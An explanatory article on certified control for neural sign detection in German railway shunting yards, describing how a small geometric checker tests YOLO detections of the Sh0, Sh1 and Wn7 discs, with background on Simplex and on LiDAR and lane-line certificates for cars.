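# Certified control for neural train sign classification

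## Reading shunting signs with a neural network

Train sign classification means finding the signs beside a railway track in a camera image and naming each one. The usual tools are neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules, but nobody can yet prove that such a network reads signs correctly. One response is certified control, in which a small conventional program checks evidence that the unproved network supplies with each detection. *Certified control for train sign classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2025) applies the idea to three signs that German railways use in shunting. The article, by two computer scientists at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, extends a 2023 workshop paper.

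### Shunting, and why it needs a camera

Most of what happens to railway vehicles between journeys is shunting, in which a locomotive might fetch wagons, push them into a siding or couple them into a new train. DB InfraGO's *408.48 Rangieren* (2024), the shunting rules of the company that runs most of Germany's track, defines shunting more broadly as any movement of vehicles in railway operation other than the running of trains. Under these rules, a shunting movement normally needs the consent of a points operator, who also passes information to the driver, except in an area of sidings where the shunting crew sets the points itself.

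Consent to move does not mean that the track ahead is empty. The trade journal Deine Bahn (2020) describes a case in which a points operator warned a driver that a passenger train was still standing on the track, and then gave consent. The driver probably braked too late. The collision pushed the passenger train about 16 metres and slightly injured five people. The journal uses the case to show how much shunting depends on someone watching the route.

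In railway yards, drivers read instructions from discs and boards beside the track. A locomotive without a driver needs the same information. Unless the railway re-equips the yard to transmit it, the locomotive needs a camera and software that can interpret the picture.

The highest Grade of Automation for railways, GoA4, is fully automatic operation. Roßbach and Leuschel say a GoA4 train must have two functions. Automatic train protection keeps the train within the safety rules and prevents collisions, and automatic train operation takes over the tasks a driver normally performs. Each must do better than a human driver and has a tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest rate of dangerous failures per hour allowed for a railway safety function.

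The work on signs was part of KI-LOK, a German research project on testing and certifying AI components for railways that ran from April 2021 to September 2024. *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb (KI-LOK)* (Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach, 2024) lists the university's partners as ITPower Solutions, neurocat, the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS and the former Thales Deutschland, now part of Hitachi Rail. Thales supplied the case study, a locomotive in a shunting yard. The locomotive's AI-based perception system detects obstacles and signs, and its conventional steering system uses those detections to decide how to move.

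The steering system is ordinary deterministic software, and the Düsseldorf group could analyse a mathematical model of it. But any guarantee about the steering holds only if the perception system's information about the yard is correct. If the perception system misses a stop sign, the steering system will drive past it, even if it obeys every stop sign in its input.

### Three discs and a black bar

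Thales gave the project a list of signs relevant to shunting, and the Düsseldorf group used nine of them in its early experiments. The later work on certified control covers three: Sh0, Sh1 and Wn7. Each is a round white disc with a black bar, and they differ only in the angle of the bar. The official names below come from the Eisenbahn-Bundesamt's *Zusammenstellung der Bestimmungen der Eisenbahn-Signalordnung 1959* (2015), the federal railway authority's compilation of the German signal rules.

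| Sign | Black bar | Official name | In English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh0 | Horizontal (0 degrees) | Halt! Fahrverbot | Stop, movement prohibited |
| Sh1 | Rising to the right (45 degrees) | Fahrverbot aufgehoben | Prohibition lifted |
| Wn7 | Vertical (90 degrees) | Die Gleissperre ist abgelegt | The derailer is off the rail |

A derailer is a device on the rail that deliberately forces a vehicle off the track before it can roll somewhere more dangerous. On a derailer's signal, Sh0 means that the derailer is in place. Sh0 also marks the ends of dead-end tracks.

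Roßbach and Leuschel call Sh1 "track-free" and treat both Sh1 and Wn7 as signs of safe passage. This shorthand is reasonable for a paper about computer vision, but the official meanings are narrower. Sh1 lifts a prohibition. When shown with a main signal at stop, it lifts the stop order for shunting movements only, and if several are waiting, the consent covers only the first. On a derailer's signal, Sh1 and Wn7 show that the derailer is off but give no consent to move. Where a mechanical Sh1 disc shares its post with a waiting sign (a yellow W), the driver must always wait for separate consent from the points operator.

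The angle of the bar therefore does not determine what the locomotive may do. Wn7 entered the rules only in December 2008, with provisional status, and the Eisenbahn-Bundesamt compilation lets railways keep using the Sh1 disc in its place until further notice. Beside a derailer, a 45-degree bar can thus mean the same as a 90-degree bar, but elsewhere in the yard it may give permission to move. A camera image cropped to the disc does not show which meaning applies, so the steering system needs that information from another source, such as a map of the yard. If it treated every Sh1 or Wn7 as permission to move, it would break the rules even if the network classified every sign correctly.

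The network itself only has to find the disc and get the bar's angle right. Colour and outline don't distinguish the three signs. The angles for "stop" and "prohibition lifted" differ by an eighth of a turn, and the angle in the picture also shifts somewhat with the camera's position. Sh1 also exists as a light signal, with two white lights rising to the right, but Roßbach and Leuschel rely on the geometry of the disc, where the bar leaves two white half-circles.

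### What the network returns

The network is a version of YOLO ("you only look once"), a widely used family of object detectors. Object detection is harder than image classification, which assigns a label to a whole picture. A detector must label each object and locate it in the picture, which may contain several objects or none.

For each object it finds, a detector such as YOLO returns a bounding box, a class and a confidence score. The bounding box is a rectangle around the object, described by two numbers for its position and two for its width and height, here as fractions of the image size. The network chooses the class from a fixed list, which includes, for instance, Sh1. The confidence score is a number between 0 and 1, and users normally discard detections that score below a set threshold. Raising the threshold removes some false detections but also some correct ones. The score is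 not independent evidence that a detection is correct, because the same unproved network produces the score, the box and the class, and it can give a wrong detection a high score.

The network is hard to prove correct, partly because its output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. The smallest of the three YOLO versions that Roßbach and Leuschel trained has 3.2 million of them, and the largest has 25.9 million. No engineer chose these numbers one by one, and none of them corresponds to a rule about signs.

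The other reason, which would apply even to a small network, is that nobody has a precise statement to prove about a sign detector. For a program that sorts a list, the statement is that the output contains the same items as the input, in order. For a sign detector, it would have to be something like "whenever the image shows an Sh1, the program reports an Sh1 at that place". But "an Sh1" refers to a metal disc in a yard, while the program receives only a grid of pixel values. The same disc produces a different grid in rain, at dusk, at 50 metres or half hidden behind a wagon, and nobody has a formula that picks out all of those grids and no others. So people label example images by hand and use the labels in place of a definition. Testing against these images can show how often the network agrees with the people who labelled them, but it doesn't cover images that nobody has labelled.

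Leuschel and colleagues met both difficulties when they studied obstacle detection, the larger part of the perception task. They concluded that its correctness cannot be described in formal mathematical terms, and they limited their formal model to the parts around the network, including the braking decision based on its output. They saw testing, including robustness checks, as the only option for the network itself.

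They were more hopeful about signs. A person on the track can have almost any shape, but an Sh0 is always a disc with a horizontal bar, and they thought it might even be possible to describe such simple shapes formally. Certified control uses this simple geometry. The approach is limited because a geometric description can specify how the disc must look in an image but cannot establish that a railway put a sign there.

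### The four outcomes and their hazards

There are four ways in which a detector's output can relate to what is really beside the track:

- A true positive is a correct detection of a sign that is present.
- A true negative is the correct absence of a detection where there is no sign.
- A false positive is a detection of a sign that is absent, or of the wrong class.
- A false negative is a sign that is present but not in the output.

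How much an error matters depends on the sign.

| Error | Stop sign (Sh0) | Proceed sign (Sh1 or Wn7) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The locomotive halts for nothing: delay | The locomotive may pass a real stop sign or run onto a derailer: danger |
| False negative | The locomotive may pass the sign: danger | The locomotive may wait although the way is open: delay |

Roßbach and Leuschel single out two dangerous errors, falsely detecting a proceed sign and missing a stop sign, and regard them as equally serious. YOLO made both errors on their test images. In one image, it mistook a real points signal, which shows drivers how the points are set, for the proceed sign Sh1. In another, whose quality the researchers had deliberately reduced, it missed the stop sign Sh0 in the lower left.

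A single mistake can fall into both dangerous cells. If the network labels an Sh0 disc as Sh1, it reports a proceed sign that does not exist and misses a real stop sign. This error is an obvious concern because the discs are so similar, and it is worse than overlooking the disc. A steering system with a map of the yard could detect that an expected sign is missing, but a mislabelled disc gives it a sign in the expected place with the opposite meaning.

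The errors in the two "delay" cells hurt nobody, but a locomotive that brakes every few metres for stop signs that aren't there is useless. Any scheme that tries to make a network safer by discarding its doubtful detections can cause both delay and danger, because a discarded detection becomes a missed sign. Missing an Sh1 only delays the locomotive, but missing an Sh0 creates the danger that the scheme was supposed to remove, unless another part of the system stops the locomotive.

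### Precision, recall and F1

Three standard figures summarise how often a detector is right. Suppose a locomotive passes 100 signs and its detector reports 90 signs, of which 72 are correct and 18 are false positives.

Precision is the share of reported signs that are correct:

precision = 72 / 90 = 0.80

Recall is the share of real signs that the detector correctly reports:

recall = 72 / 100 = 0.72

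The F1 score combines the two in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.72 / 1.52 ≈ 0.76

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector can't earn a good score by being extremely cautious. If the detector reported only one of the 100 signs and got it right, its precision would be 1.0 and its recall 0.01. The ordinary average of those is about 0.5, but the F1 score is about 0.02. None of the formulas include true negatives. Almost every patch of every image is sky, gravel or fence that the detector rightly ignores, and counting those patches would make any detector look excellent.

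Precision, recall and F1 do not depend on which sign the detector got wrong. If all 18 false positives in the example are Sh0 reports at places where there is no sign, the locomotive makes 18 unnecessary stops. If they are all Sh1 reports on discs that are really Sh0, it has 18 chances to run past a stop sign into whatever is behind it. Precision is 0.80, recall 0.72 and F1 0.76 in both cases.

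## How certified control divides the work

Certified control tests each output before the vehicle acts on it. The steering system acts on one report at a time, and an F1 score, which averages over many images, can't show whether a particular Sh1 report is correct.

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) proposed the architecture for self-driving cars because they doubted that test driving or formal proof, the usual ways to gain confidence in software, would work for such cars. Test driving takes too long. They cite an estimate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that they have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, and any change to the code invalidates the record. Formal proof takes a lot of work. Proving the correctness of seL4, an operating system kernel with about 10,000 lines of code, took about 200,000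 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years. A neural network that reads the road is even harder to prove correct, for the same reasons as a sign detector. They therefore looked for a design in which most of the software needs no proof.

### From sensor to actuator

In their design, a decision passes through five stages:

1. A sensor, such as a camera or a laser scanner, takes a reading and adds a digital signature, so that the checker can detect tampering.
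2. The controller interprets the readings and chooses an action, such as driving on at the current speed. It is the large, unproved part of the system and may use neural networks.
3. The controller assembles a certificate. This holds the proposed action, the sensor readings that support it and, where needed, an interpretation of those readings, such as the position of the lane lines.
4. The checker, a small conventional program, tests the certificate against fixed conditions. The designers write these conditions in advance, together with an argument that any action meeting them is safe.
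5. If the certificate passes, the checker forwards the action to the actuators, which work the motor, steering and brakes. If it fails, the checker blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

The checker only tests whether the evidence supports the controller's answer, and does not work out for itself where the lane is or what lies ahead. In one prototype, it also orders a stop when no certificate has arrived for 0.8 seconds, so the car keeps moving only while acceptable certificates keep arriving.

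### Finding and checking

Dividing the work this way helps only when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some time with a pencil, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The result is equally certain whether the factors came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a faulty program.

People who verify neural networks have used the same approach for their own tools, which are too complex to prove correct. The tool produces evidence for its verdict, and a smaller program checks the evidence. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) requires the checker to be significantly simpler than the tool and its approval to still give a strong guarantee. It is easy to meet only one of these requirements. For example, a sign checker that only tested whether the bounding box lay inside the image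 would be very simple, but its approval would guarantee almost nothing.

Some answers have no short check. Jackson and colleagues give the example of deciding whether two graphs (sets of points joined by links) have the same structure. If a program answers "yes", it can supply the matching between the points, and a checker can go through it link by link. If the answer is "no", there is no matching to supply, and the checker would apparently have to try every possible one. Jackson and colleagues add that probabilistic checks can sometimes be used instead. Sign detection has the same asymmetry. The network can support "there is an Sh1 here" with a box and a class, but it has no region to offer as evidence that "there is no stop sign in this image", so a checker would have to search the whole image itself.

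### What still has to work

The trusted base consists of the parts that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold. In encrypted messaging, for example, the programs at both ends must encrypt and decrypt correctly, but the network between them can be faulty or hostile without exposing the message. In certified control, the trusted base contains the checker, the sensors, the low-level control and the actuators. It excludes the controller and all its perception software.

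The checker has to be isolated from the controller. If the controller could overwrite the checker's memory or use up its computing time, a fault in the controller could disable the checker. Jackson and colleagues ran the parts of one prototype in separate software containers. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, went further and used a hypervisor, a program that splits one chip between two isolated systems. The neural network ran under Linux in one system, and the safety functions ran in the other.

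### Simplex and its blind spot

Nesti and colleagues' system follows an older design, Simplex, which also uses a simpler program to guard against errors in an unproved one. In Simplex, a high-performance program normally runs the machine, and a monitor can switch control to a simple backup program. The designers work out in advance the set of states from which the backup can still keep the machine safe, and the monitor switches before the machine leaves that set. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, in which a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the earlier model's limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, recommends a version of Simplex for systems whose learned parts nobody can fully verify.

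Simplex guards against bad control decisions, but it normally assumes that the machine perceives its surroundings correctly. That is reasonable for one of the test systems that Nesti and colleagues used, a pendulum that a rotating arm holds upright, because a sensor can measure the pendulum's angle directly. In a shunting yard, no sensor can directly measure whether a sign means stop. If the network classifies an Sh0 (stop) sign as an Sh1, the backup program receives the same wrong classification and has no input that would trigger the brake. The perception software therefore stays in the trusted base, although it is the part that nobody can prove correct.

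Jackson and colleagues considered a monitor with its own, simpler perception but rejected it because they thought it could not be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive at once. A verifiable monitor is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing. A tolerant monitor intervenes only when the proposed action is a safety risk. A sensitive monitor prevents accidents across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

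A monitor can easily have any two of verifiability, sensitivity and tolerance if the third does not matter. A monitor that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. A monitor that is both sensitive and tolerant has to distinguish real dangers from harmless clutter, which takes complicated software that is hard to verify.

In snow, for example, a car's LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam, picks up snowflakes as well as obstacles. A simple monitor might brake whenever more than a set share of the beams come back from nearby. A low threshold makes the car brake for snow, but with a high one it may hit a motorcycle, which reflects only a few of the beams. Filtering out the snow in the monitor would solve the problem, but then someone would have to verify the filter too. Certified control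 puts the filter in the controller, and the checker tests only the points that remain.

| Architecture | Source of the picture used for safety decisions | What must work, besides sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The machine's ordinary perception software | Perception software, backup program, monitor |
| Monitor with its own perception | The monitor | Monitor, including its perception |
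| Certified control | The controller, with evidence | Checker |

### Can a monitor have all three?

The argument is informal and rests on the observation that good perception has so far needed complicated software. A simple perception method that worked well would refute it. A group at the University of Illinois and elsewhere, including Lui Sha, who devised Simplex, has come closest to producing one. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave a monitor its own LiDAR-based obstacle detector. The detector uses geometry instead of a neural network, and they could derive how tall an obstacle must be for the detector to find it at a given distance.

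Researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, which contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 of these as possibly missed, but inspection showed that the detector had missed none. The hand-made labels were inaccurate in 153 cases, and in the other 10 the detector had found the vehicle but split it into pieces. In simulation, the monitor prevented every physically avoidable collision as long as the car started below a calculated safe speed of 17.71 metres per second, about 64 km/h.

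A monitor can be verifiable and, in clear weather, sensitive to stationary obstacles. The analysis assumes that each beam returns from the first solid object it meets, but dust, smoke, fog and rain can prevent this. By the group's rule of thumb, haze cuts the scanner's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, which also lowers the safe speed. The analysis covers only missed obstacles and sets no limit on false alarms, so the monitor's tolerance remains unproved.

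Later tests suggest that the design sacrifices tolerance. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car passing an obstacle in a neighbouring lane. The car completed all ten runs with the neural network alone, but only one with Perception Simplex, because the monitor treated the obstacle as a danger and stopped the car. It completed seven when the monitor could use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. That change means the safety decision again relies on unproved output, and the researchers assumed in their tests that the lane estimate was correct. Ten runs of one scenario are not many, but the result fits the argument that a monitor has to give up one of the three.

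Under certified control, if a bug keeps the controller from assembling a good certificate, the checker stops the car even if the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they concede that this is harder to accept where the intervention is itself risky.

Perception Simplex is simple because it leaves out classification. A car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. The method's success is less helpful for signs, which have to be classified because an Sh0 and an Sh1 differ only in their class. A monitor that read signs independently would have to search the whole image and classify what it found, which might well require a second neural network. In certified control, the checker receives the location and the claimed class, and only has to test whether the class fits the image at that location.

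### A certificate for an empty road

The most fully worked example in Jackson and colleagues' paper is a certificate for driving straight ahead. Its evidence is a selection of LiDAR points arranged in horizontal rows, with the points that the controller takes for snowflakes left out. The checker tests three things:

- Distance: every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
- Spread: the rows extend across the lane from side to side and from bottom to top.
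- Density: neighbouring points in a row, and neighbouring rows, are no further apart than a set maximum, and no point strays too far from the height of its row.

Each LiDAR point shows that the beam travelled to it without hitting anything. If the points are far enough away and close enough together, no large obstacle can stand in front of them. The paper states this precisely in its line segment lemma, which concerns a row of points on a line between a left and a right edge, with a maximum spacing δ. If the first point is within δ of the left edge, the last is within δ of the right edge, and neighbours are at most δ apart, then every segment between the edges that is longer than δ contains at least one of the points.

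Suppose that the lane is 3 metres wide, δ is 0.5 metres, and the points lie 0.3, 0.7, 1.2, 1.6, 2.1 and 2.6 metres from the left edge. A box 0.6 metres wide must cover at least one point wherever it sits in the lane, because neighbouring points are at most 0.5 metres apart and the outermost points are less than 0.5 metres from the lane's edges. For example, a box reaching from 1.25 to 1.85 metres covers the point at 1.6. But a post 0.4 metres wide could stand between 0.75 and 1.15 metres without touching a point, so the certificate would not rule it out.

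If the box stood closer than the stopping distance, the beam towards 1.6 would have bounced off it, and the LiDAR would have recorded a distance shorter than the stopping distance. The distance check found no recorded distance that short, so the box cannot be there. If the controller left out the point at 1.6 to pass the distance check, the gap from 1.2 to 2.1 would be 0.9 metres, and the density check would fail.

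### Two claims to prove

The safety argument has two parts, and either can fail even if the other holds. First, the code must meet its specification, so the checker must accept a certificate only if it satisfies the written conditions on distance, spread and density. Second, the specification must imply the safety requirement, so whenever those conditions hold, there must actually be no obstacle above a certain size within the stopping distance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces this two-part argument to Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 work on requirements, in which facts about the environment and a system's specification must together imply what its users need.

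For the first half, Jackson and colleagues wrote a proof by hand. They annotated the checker's code with statements that hold at each point, including one for each loop that stays true on every pass, and showed that the final statement matches the specification. They assumed that the certificate contains data of the right types, which Python, the checker's programming language, does not enforce. They expect a real system to use a stricter language.

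For the second half, they proved the lemma by hand for any number of points. They also checked it with Z3, a program that searches for counterexamples to logical statements, and it found none for any number of points from 3 to 99.

The connections between these pieces are less precise than the pieces themselves. For example, the written conditions require each row to reach or pass the edges of the lane, but the lemma assumes that the row's end points are within δ of the edges. This mismatch is harmless because points outside the lane cannot create a gap inside it.

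The stated size limit, however, is slightly too small. The requirement is meant to guarantee that no nearby obstacle is both wider than the point spacing and taller than the row spacing plus the permitted deviation of a point from its row. Suppose the rows are 20 centimetres apart and the deviation is at most 5 centimetres, so the guarantee covers any obstacle that is wide enough and taller than 25 centimetres. If the points in the lower row all lie 5 centimetres low and those in the upper row all lie 5 centimetres high, the gap between them is 30 centimetres, and a wide obstacle 28 centimetres tall fits inside. The limit should be the row spacing plus twice the deviation. Z3 could not have caught this error, because the lemma it checked concerns points on a single line, and the paper extends the result to obstacles with both width and height in a few sentences of prose.

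### How small the checker is

The LiDAR checker has 32 lines of code, while the software that produces the certificate has 2,162, almost 70 times as many. Most of those are in two general-purpose libraries, with 739 and 1,325 lines. The other 98 lines were written specially for the certificate, so without the libraries the ratio would be about 3 to 1. The libraries belong in the comparison because a monitor that filtered snow itself would need them or something like them. The comparison does not cover the sensors and actuators, which also remain in the trusted base.

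Jackson and colleagues made the checker smaller by requiring the controller to supply the certificate's points in sorted order. In an early version, the points were unsorted and the checker had to sort them. The change removed Python's sorting routine from the trusted base and made the proof nearly trivial. The proof covers the later version, but the model car in their experiments ran the early one.

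The tests used a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The checker accepted certificates when confetti fell in front of the car and the road behind it was clear. When the researchers altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded the points on the cables, the checker rejected the certificate because the missing points left gaps. The paper reports these as demonstrations and gives no error rates. It acknowledges that a certificate's meaning is limited, because a paper bag and a falling rock can block the same beams, and a tall, thin object or a slanting one can slip between the points.

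### A certificate for lane lines

The same paper describes a second certificate that is much closer to sign reading, because its evidence is a camera image. The certificate contains the image, two curves that the controller proposes as the lane edges, brightness and colour thresholds, and a matrix that converts between the camera's view and a view from above.

The checker first applies a geometric test. Seen from above, the curves must run parallel and lie about a lane's width apart, which is 12 feet (3.7 metres) on an American freeway. Curves could pass this test without corresponding to any paint, so the checker then compares them with the image. It picks out edges and bright areas, converts the proposed curves back into the camera's view, and measures how well each curve matches those features. The best match must be strong enough and lie on the proposed curve. These steps use classical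 image processing, without a neural network.

Jackson and colleagues tried the checker on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that finds lanes with a neural network. The checker caught several wrong lane detections, which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5 metres. They considered this too slow for a production system, but within a factor of ten of the speed needed. The checker had 325 lines of code, compared with 1,072 for a basic lane finder they wrote for the model car. Nobody had formally verified the checker.

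The checker also rejected certificates that it should have accepted. When cars queued at a traffic light hid the lane lines, the checker had no paint to match. In another case, the right-hand line was so faded that the match fell below the threshold. The researchers argue that certified control only exposes this problem, and that self-driving cars may need better road markings. A designer willing to rely on faint lines could lower the threshold, but this would weaken the guarantee.

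They were also worried about false acceptances. Sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line, and this had apparently led a Tesla to steer towards a barrier. Their geometric test rejected the one such image they tried, but they thought another might pass. So they designed a third certificate, which adds LiDAR points to show that the lines lie on the ground. It correctly rejected a lane line made of tape on a raised platform. But the controller supplies no evidence for where it places the ground, so the software that finds the ground has to be part of the trusted base. The conversion matrix in the camera certificate has the same problem. If the controller supplies a wrong matrix, edges that are not parallel on the road can look parallel from above.

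They call the camera certificate inherently less trustworthy than the LiDAR one. A LiDAR point records a physical fact, the distance a beam travelled before it met a surface, whereas a lane line is a social convention. Paint does not physically stop a car, and a white stripe in an image marks a lane only because road authorities and drivers treat it as one.

### Later uses of the division

Researchers have since applied the division between proposing and checking to other machines. Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Planning to Stop*, cite certified control as a forerunner of their planner for robots that must pass through tight spaces and stop at an exact spot. Their software proposes a motion, and a verifier accepts it only with evidence that the robot's whole body stays clear of obstacles, can brake safely and comes to rest inside the goal. On 139 tasks with a tolerance of 5 centimetres,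 their planner produced an accepted motion for 61 within 15 seconds. The best of the outside route planners they adapted found routes for 119 of the tasks, but only 13 of these yielded an accepted certificate. A controller that performs its task well may still fail to produce the evidence a checker needs, unless it is designed with the checker in mind. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's map marks every occupied space, which leaves perception in the trusted base.

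*Proof-Carrying Contracts* applies the idea to AI agents that request operations from other software. The agent must supply a proof that the operation meets its obligations, though a separate program may write the proof. The agent need not explain how it chose the operation. This approach is modeled on proof-carrying code, which Necula introduced in 1997. In that scheme, the supplier of a program has to construct the proof, and the recipient only has to check it.

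The word "certificate" has another meaning in related research. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025), it is a mathematical function, often a neural network, that separates a machine's safe states from its unsafe ones. The paper's monitor checks this function for the states the machine could reach in the next moments, not evidence about what a camera has seen.

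### What changes for signs

Roßbach and Leuschel applied the architecture, previously used for cars, to train signs. They noted that its results on lane lines were promising but that nobody knew whether it would suit sign classification. Their certificate contains the image, the claimed class and the bounding box, but no proposed action. The checker accepts or rejects a detection, and the steering system separately decides how to move.

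Signs, like lane lines, are conventions. The sign checker's conditions can describe two pale half-circles at a certain angle, and someone could in principle prove that the code tests for them correctly. The other half of the argument, that these shapes mean a sign stands beside the track, has no counterpart to the line segment lemma, because an image can contain the shapes without a sign being there. Tests are needed to measure how often the shapes and a sign occur together.

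The certificates also differ in what happens when evidence is missing. The LiDAR certificate has to cover the whole lane, so leaving out a point creates a gap that stops the car. A sign certificate covers only one box, and if the network misses a sign, it sends no certificate for the checker to reject. Roßbach and Leuschel say they must rely on other measures, such as systematic testing, for unrecognised signs.

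When the checker rejects a certificate, the car brakes, so an overcautious checker causes delays. In the train, a rejection instead removes a sign from the steering system's input, and that sign may be a real Sh0.

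## The certificate and the geometric test for a sign

The bar on each of the three shunting signs cuts the white disc into two pale pieces, each a little less than a half-disc. The pieces lie above and below the bar on an Sh0 (stop), to its left and right on a Wn7, and on either side of a diagonal on an Sh1. Roßbach and Leuschel's checker looks for two such pieces and measures their angle.

### What the controller sends

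Suppose the camera delivers an image 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 pixels high, in which a stop disc measures 48 pixels across. The network, which is the YOLOv8 version of the detector, returns the class Sh0, a confidence score and a box 62 pixels square around the disc. A thin layer of code around the network then packs three items into a certificate:

- the original image
- the claimed class, here Sh0
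- the bounding box (x, y, w, h), here with w = 62/1,920 ≈ 0.032 and h = 62/1,080 ≈ 0.057

The certificate is a Python object in the prototype and leaves out the confidence score. For a production system, Roßbach and Leuschel, like Jackson and colleagues, would prefer a checker written in a stricter, statically typed language.

The certificate also lacks the digital signature used in Jackson and colleagues' design, so the code that copies the image into the certificate must also work correctly.

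In the article's description of the prototype, the checker crops the image to the box. In the article's tests, however, the image was cropped before it reached the checker, and *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) describes the same order for its simulated train. A checker that receives only the cropped patch cannot confirm that the patch came from the camera's image, so the cropping code then becomes part of the trusted base.

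### From the crop to the outlines

The checker resizes the crop to 206 by 206 pixels and converts it to greyscale, so that each pixel has a single brightness value. In the example, the resizing enlarges the patch about 3.3 times and gives the disc a radius of about 80 pixels.

Next, the checker looks for contours, the outlines of connected regions, using the findContours function from OpenCV, an open-source image-processing library. According to OpenCV's manual page *Structural Analysis and Shape Descriptors*, the function treats its input as a black-and-white image in which every nonzero pixel is white. A greyscale photograph contains hardly any pixels of exactly zero, so the function would find one white region covering almost the whole crop.

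Some earlier step must therefore turn the grey pixels into black and white ones, but neither paper on the sign checker describes it. OpenCV's tutorial *Contour Features* shows a common way to do it. Pixels brighter than 127, on a scale from 0 to 255, become white, and the rest become black. The tutorial then uses the same library functions as the checker to find outlines, calculate their areas and fit lines to them.

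The choice of threshold can determine whether a sign passes. With a fixed threshold of 127, white paint with a brightness of 200 stays white. If the light halves, the brightness drops to 100, both pieces of the disc turn black, and the checker has no outlines to measure. Roßbach and Leuschel's test images include signs at half brightness, so their code may well use a different method to set the threshold. OpenCV offers several methods, including one that adapts the threshold to each part of the image. Whichever method they used, the threshold is an extra setting that the written specification leaves out.

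In the example, the black bar now separates two white regions, and findContours returns an outline for each. It may also return outlines from the background, such as a mast or the side of a wagon. The checker discards any outline whose area is too small or too large.

### Measuring the angle

For each outline that remains, the checker fits a straight line through its points. A half-disc is about twice as long as it is high, so the best-fitting line runs lengthwise, parallel to the bar. If the bar in the example is 30 pixels thick, each piece is 157 pixels long and 65 high.

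The fit gives the line's direction as a vector v with a horizontal and a vertical component. The checker converts this vector into σ, the angle between the line and the horizontal:

σ(c) = 180 · arccos(e₁ · v) / (π · |v|)

Here c is the outline, |v| is the length of v, and e₁ is a horizontal vector of length 1. The product e₁ · v is the horizontal component of v. The arccosine turns it into an angle in radians, and the factor 180/π converts that to degrees. The angle is 0 degrees for a horizontal line with v = (1, 0), 45 degrees for a diagonal with v = (0.707, 0.707), and 90 degrees for a vertical line.

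The division by |v| should be inside the arccosine. The error does not affect the result because, according to the OpenCV 3.2 manual, the vector is normalised to length 1.

### The six conditions

Roßbach and Leuschel call their sign specification an ontology. An image counts as a given sign if it contains a pair of outlines, c₁ and c₂, that meets six conditions. In the table, A is the area of an outline, h and w are the height and width of the image, and a is the expected angle, which is 0 degrees for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7. Conditions that mention cᵢ apply to both outlines.

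| No. | Condition | Tolerance in the prototype | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 − δ₁)A(c₁) ≤ A(c₂) ≤ (1 + δ₁)A(c₁) | δ₁ = 0.2 | The areas are similar |
| 2 | (1 − δ₂)σ(c₁) ≤ σ(c₂) ≤ (1 + δ₂)σ(c₁) | δ₂ = 0.2 | The angles are similar |
| 3 | δ₃h ≤ A(cᵢ) ≤ δ₄h | δ₃ = 0.1, δ₄ = 0.3 | The size suits the height of the image |
| 4 | δ₃w ≤ A(cᵢ) ≤ δ₄w | δ₃ = 0.1, δ₄ = 0.3 | The size suits the width of the image |
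| 5 | c₁ ∩ c₂ = ∅ | none | The pieces do not overlap |
| 6 | −90δ₅ ≤ σ(cᵢ) − a ≤ 90δ₅ | δ₅ = 0.2 | Each angle is within 18 degrees of the expected one |

Only condition 6 depends on the claimed class, so the same code works for all three signs, with a different value of a for each. Condition 5 also prevents the checker from pairing an outline with itself, which would let a single pale stripe at the right angle pass.

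The program first applies the size limits, then compares the remaining outlines in pairs for similar area and angle. When it finds a matching pair, it compares their angle with the one expected for the claimed class. The checker accepts the certificate if a pair passes every test and rejects the certificate otherwise.

### A stop sign that passes

The example disc has a radius r of 80 pixels, and each edge of the bar lies a distance b of 15 pixels from the centre. The area of the piece beyond one edge, with the arccosine in radians, is:

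A = r² · arccos(b/r) − b · √(r² − b²) = 6,400 × 1.382 − 15 × 78.6 ≈ 7,667 pixels

Suppose the upper piece has this area, but a shadow reduces the lower one to 7,000 pixels. The camera leans a little, so the upper piece measures 6 degrees and the lower one 7. The checks then go as follows:

- Condition 1: 80% to 120% of 7,667 is 6,134 to 9,200, and 7,000 lies in that range.
- Condition 2: 80% to 120% of 6 degrees is 4.8 to 7.2 degrees, and 7 lies in that range.
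- Conditions 3 and 4: the crop has 206 × 206 = 42,436 pixels, of which the pieces cover 18.1% and 16.5%. Both figures lie between 10% and 30%, if the limits are meant as fractions of the crop's area.
- Condition 5: the bar keeps the pieces apart.
- Condition 6: 6 and 7 degrees are both within 18 degrees of 0.

The checker accepts the detection as an Sh0. If the network had labelled the same disc Sh1, the expected angle would have been 45 degrees. The angles of the pieces would have differed from it by 39 and 38 degrees, and the checker would have rejected the certificate. In this case the rules prevent the dangerous error of reading a stop disc as a proceed sign.

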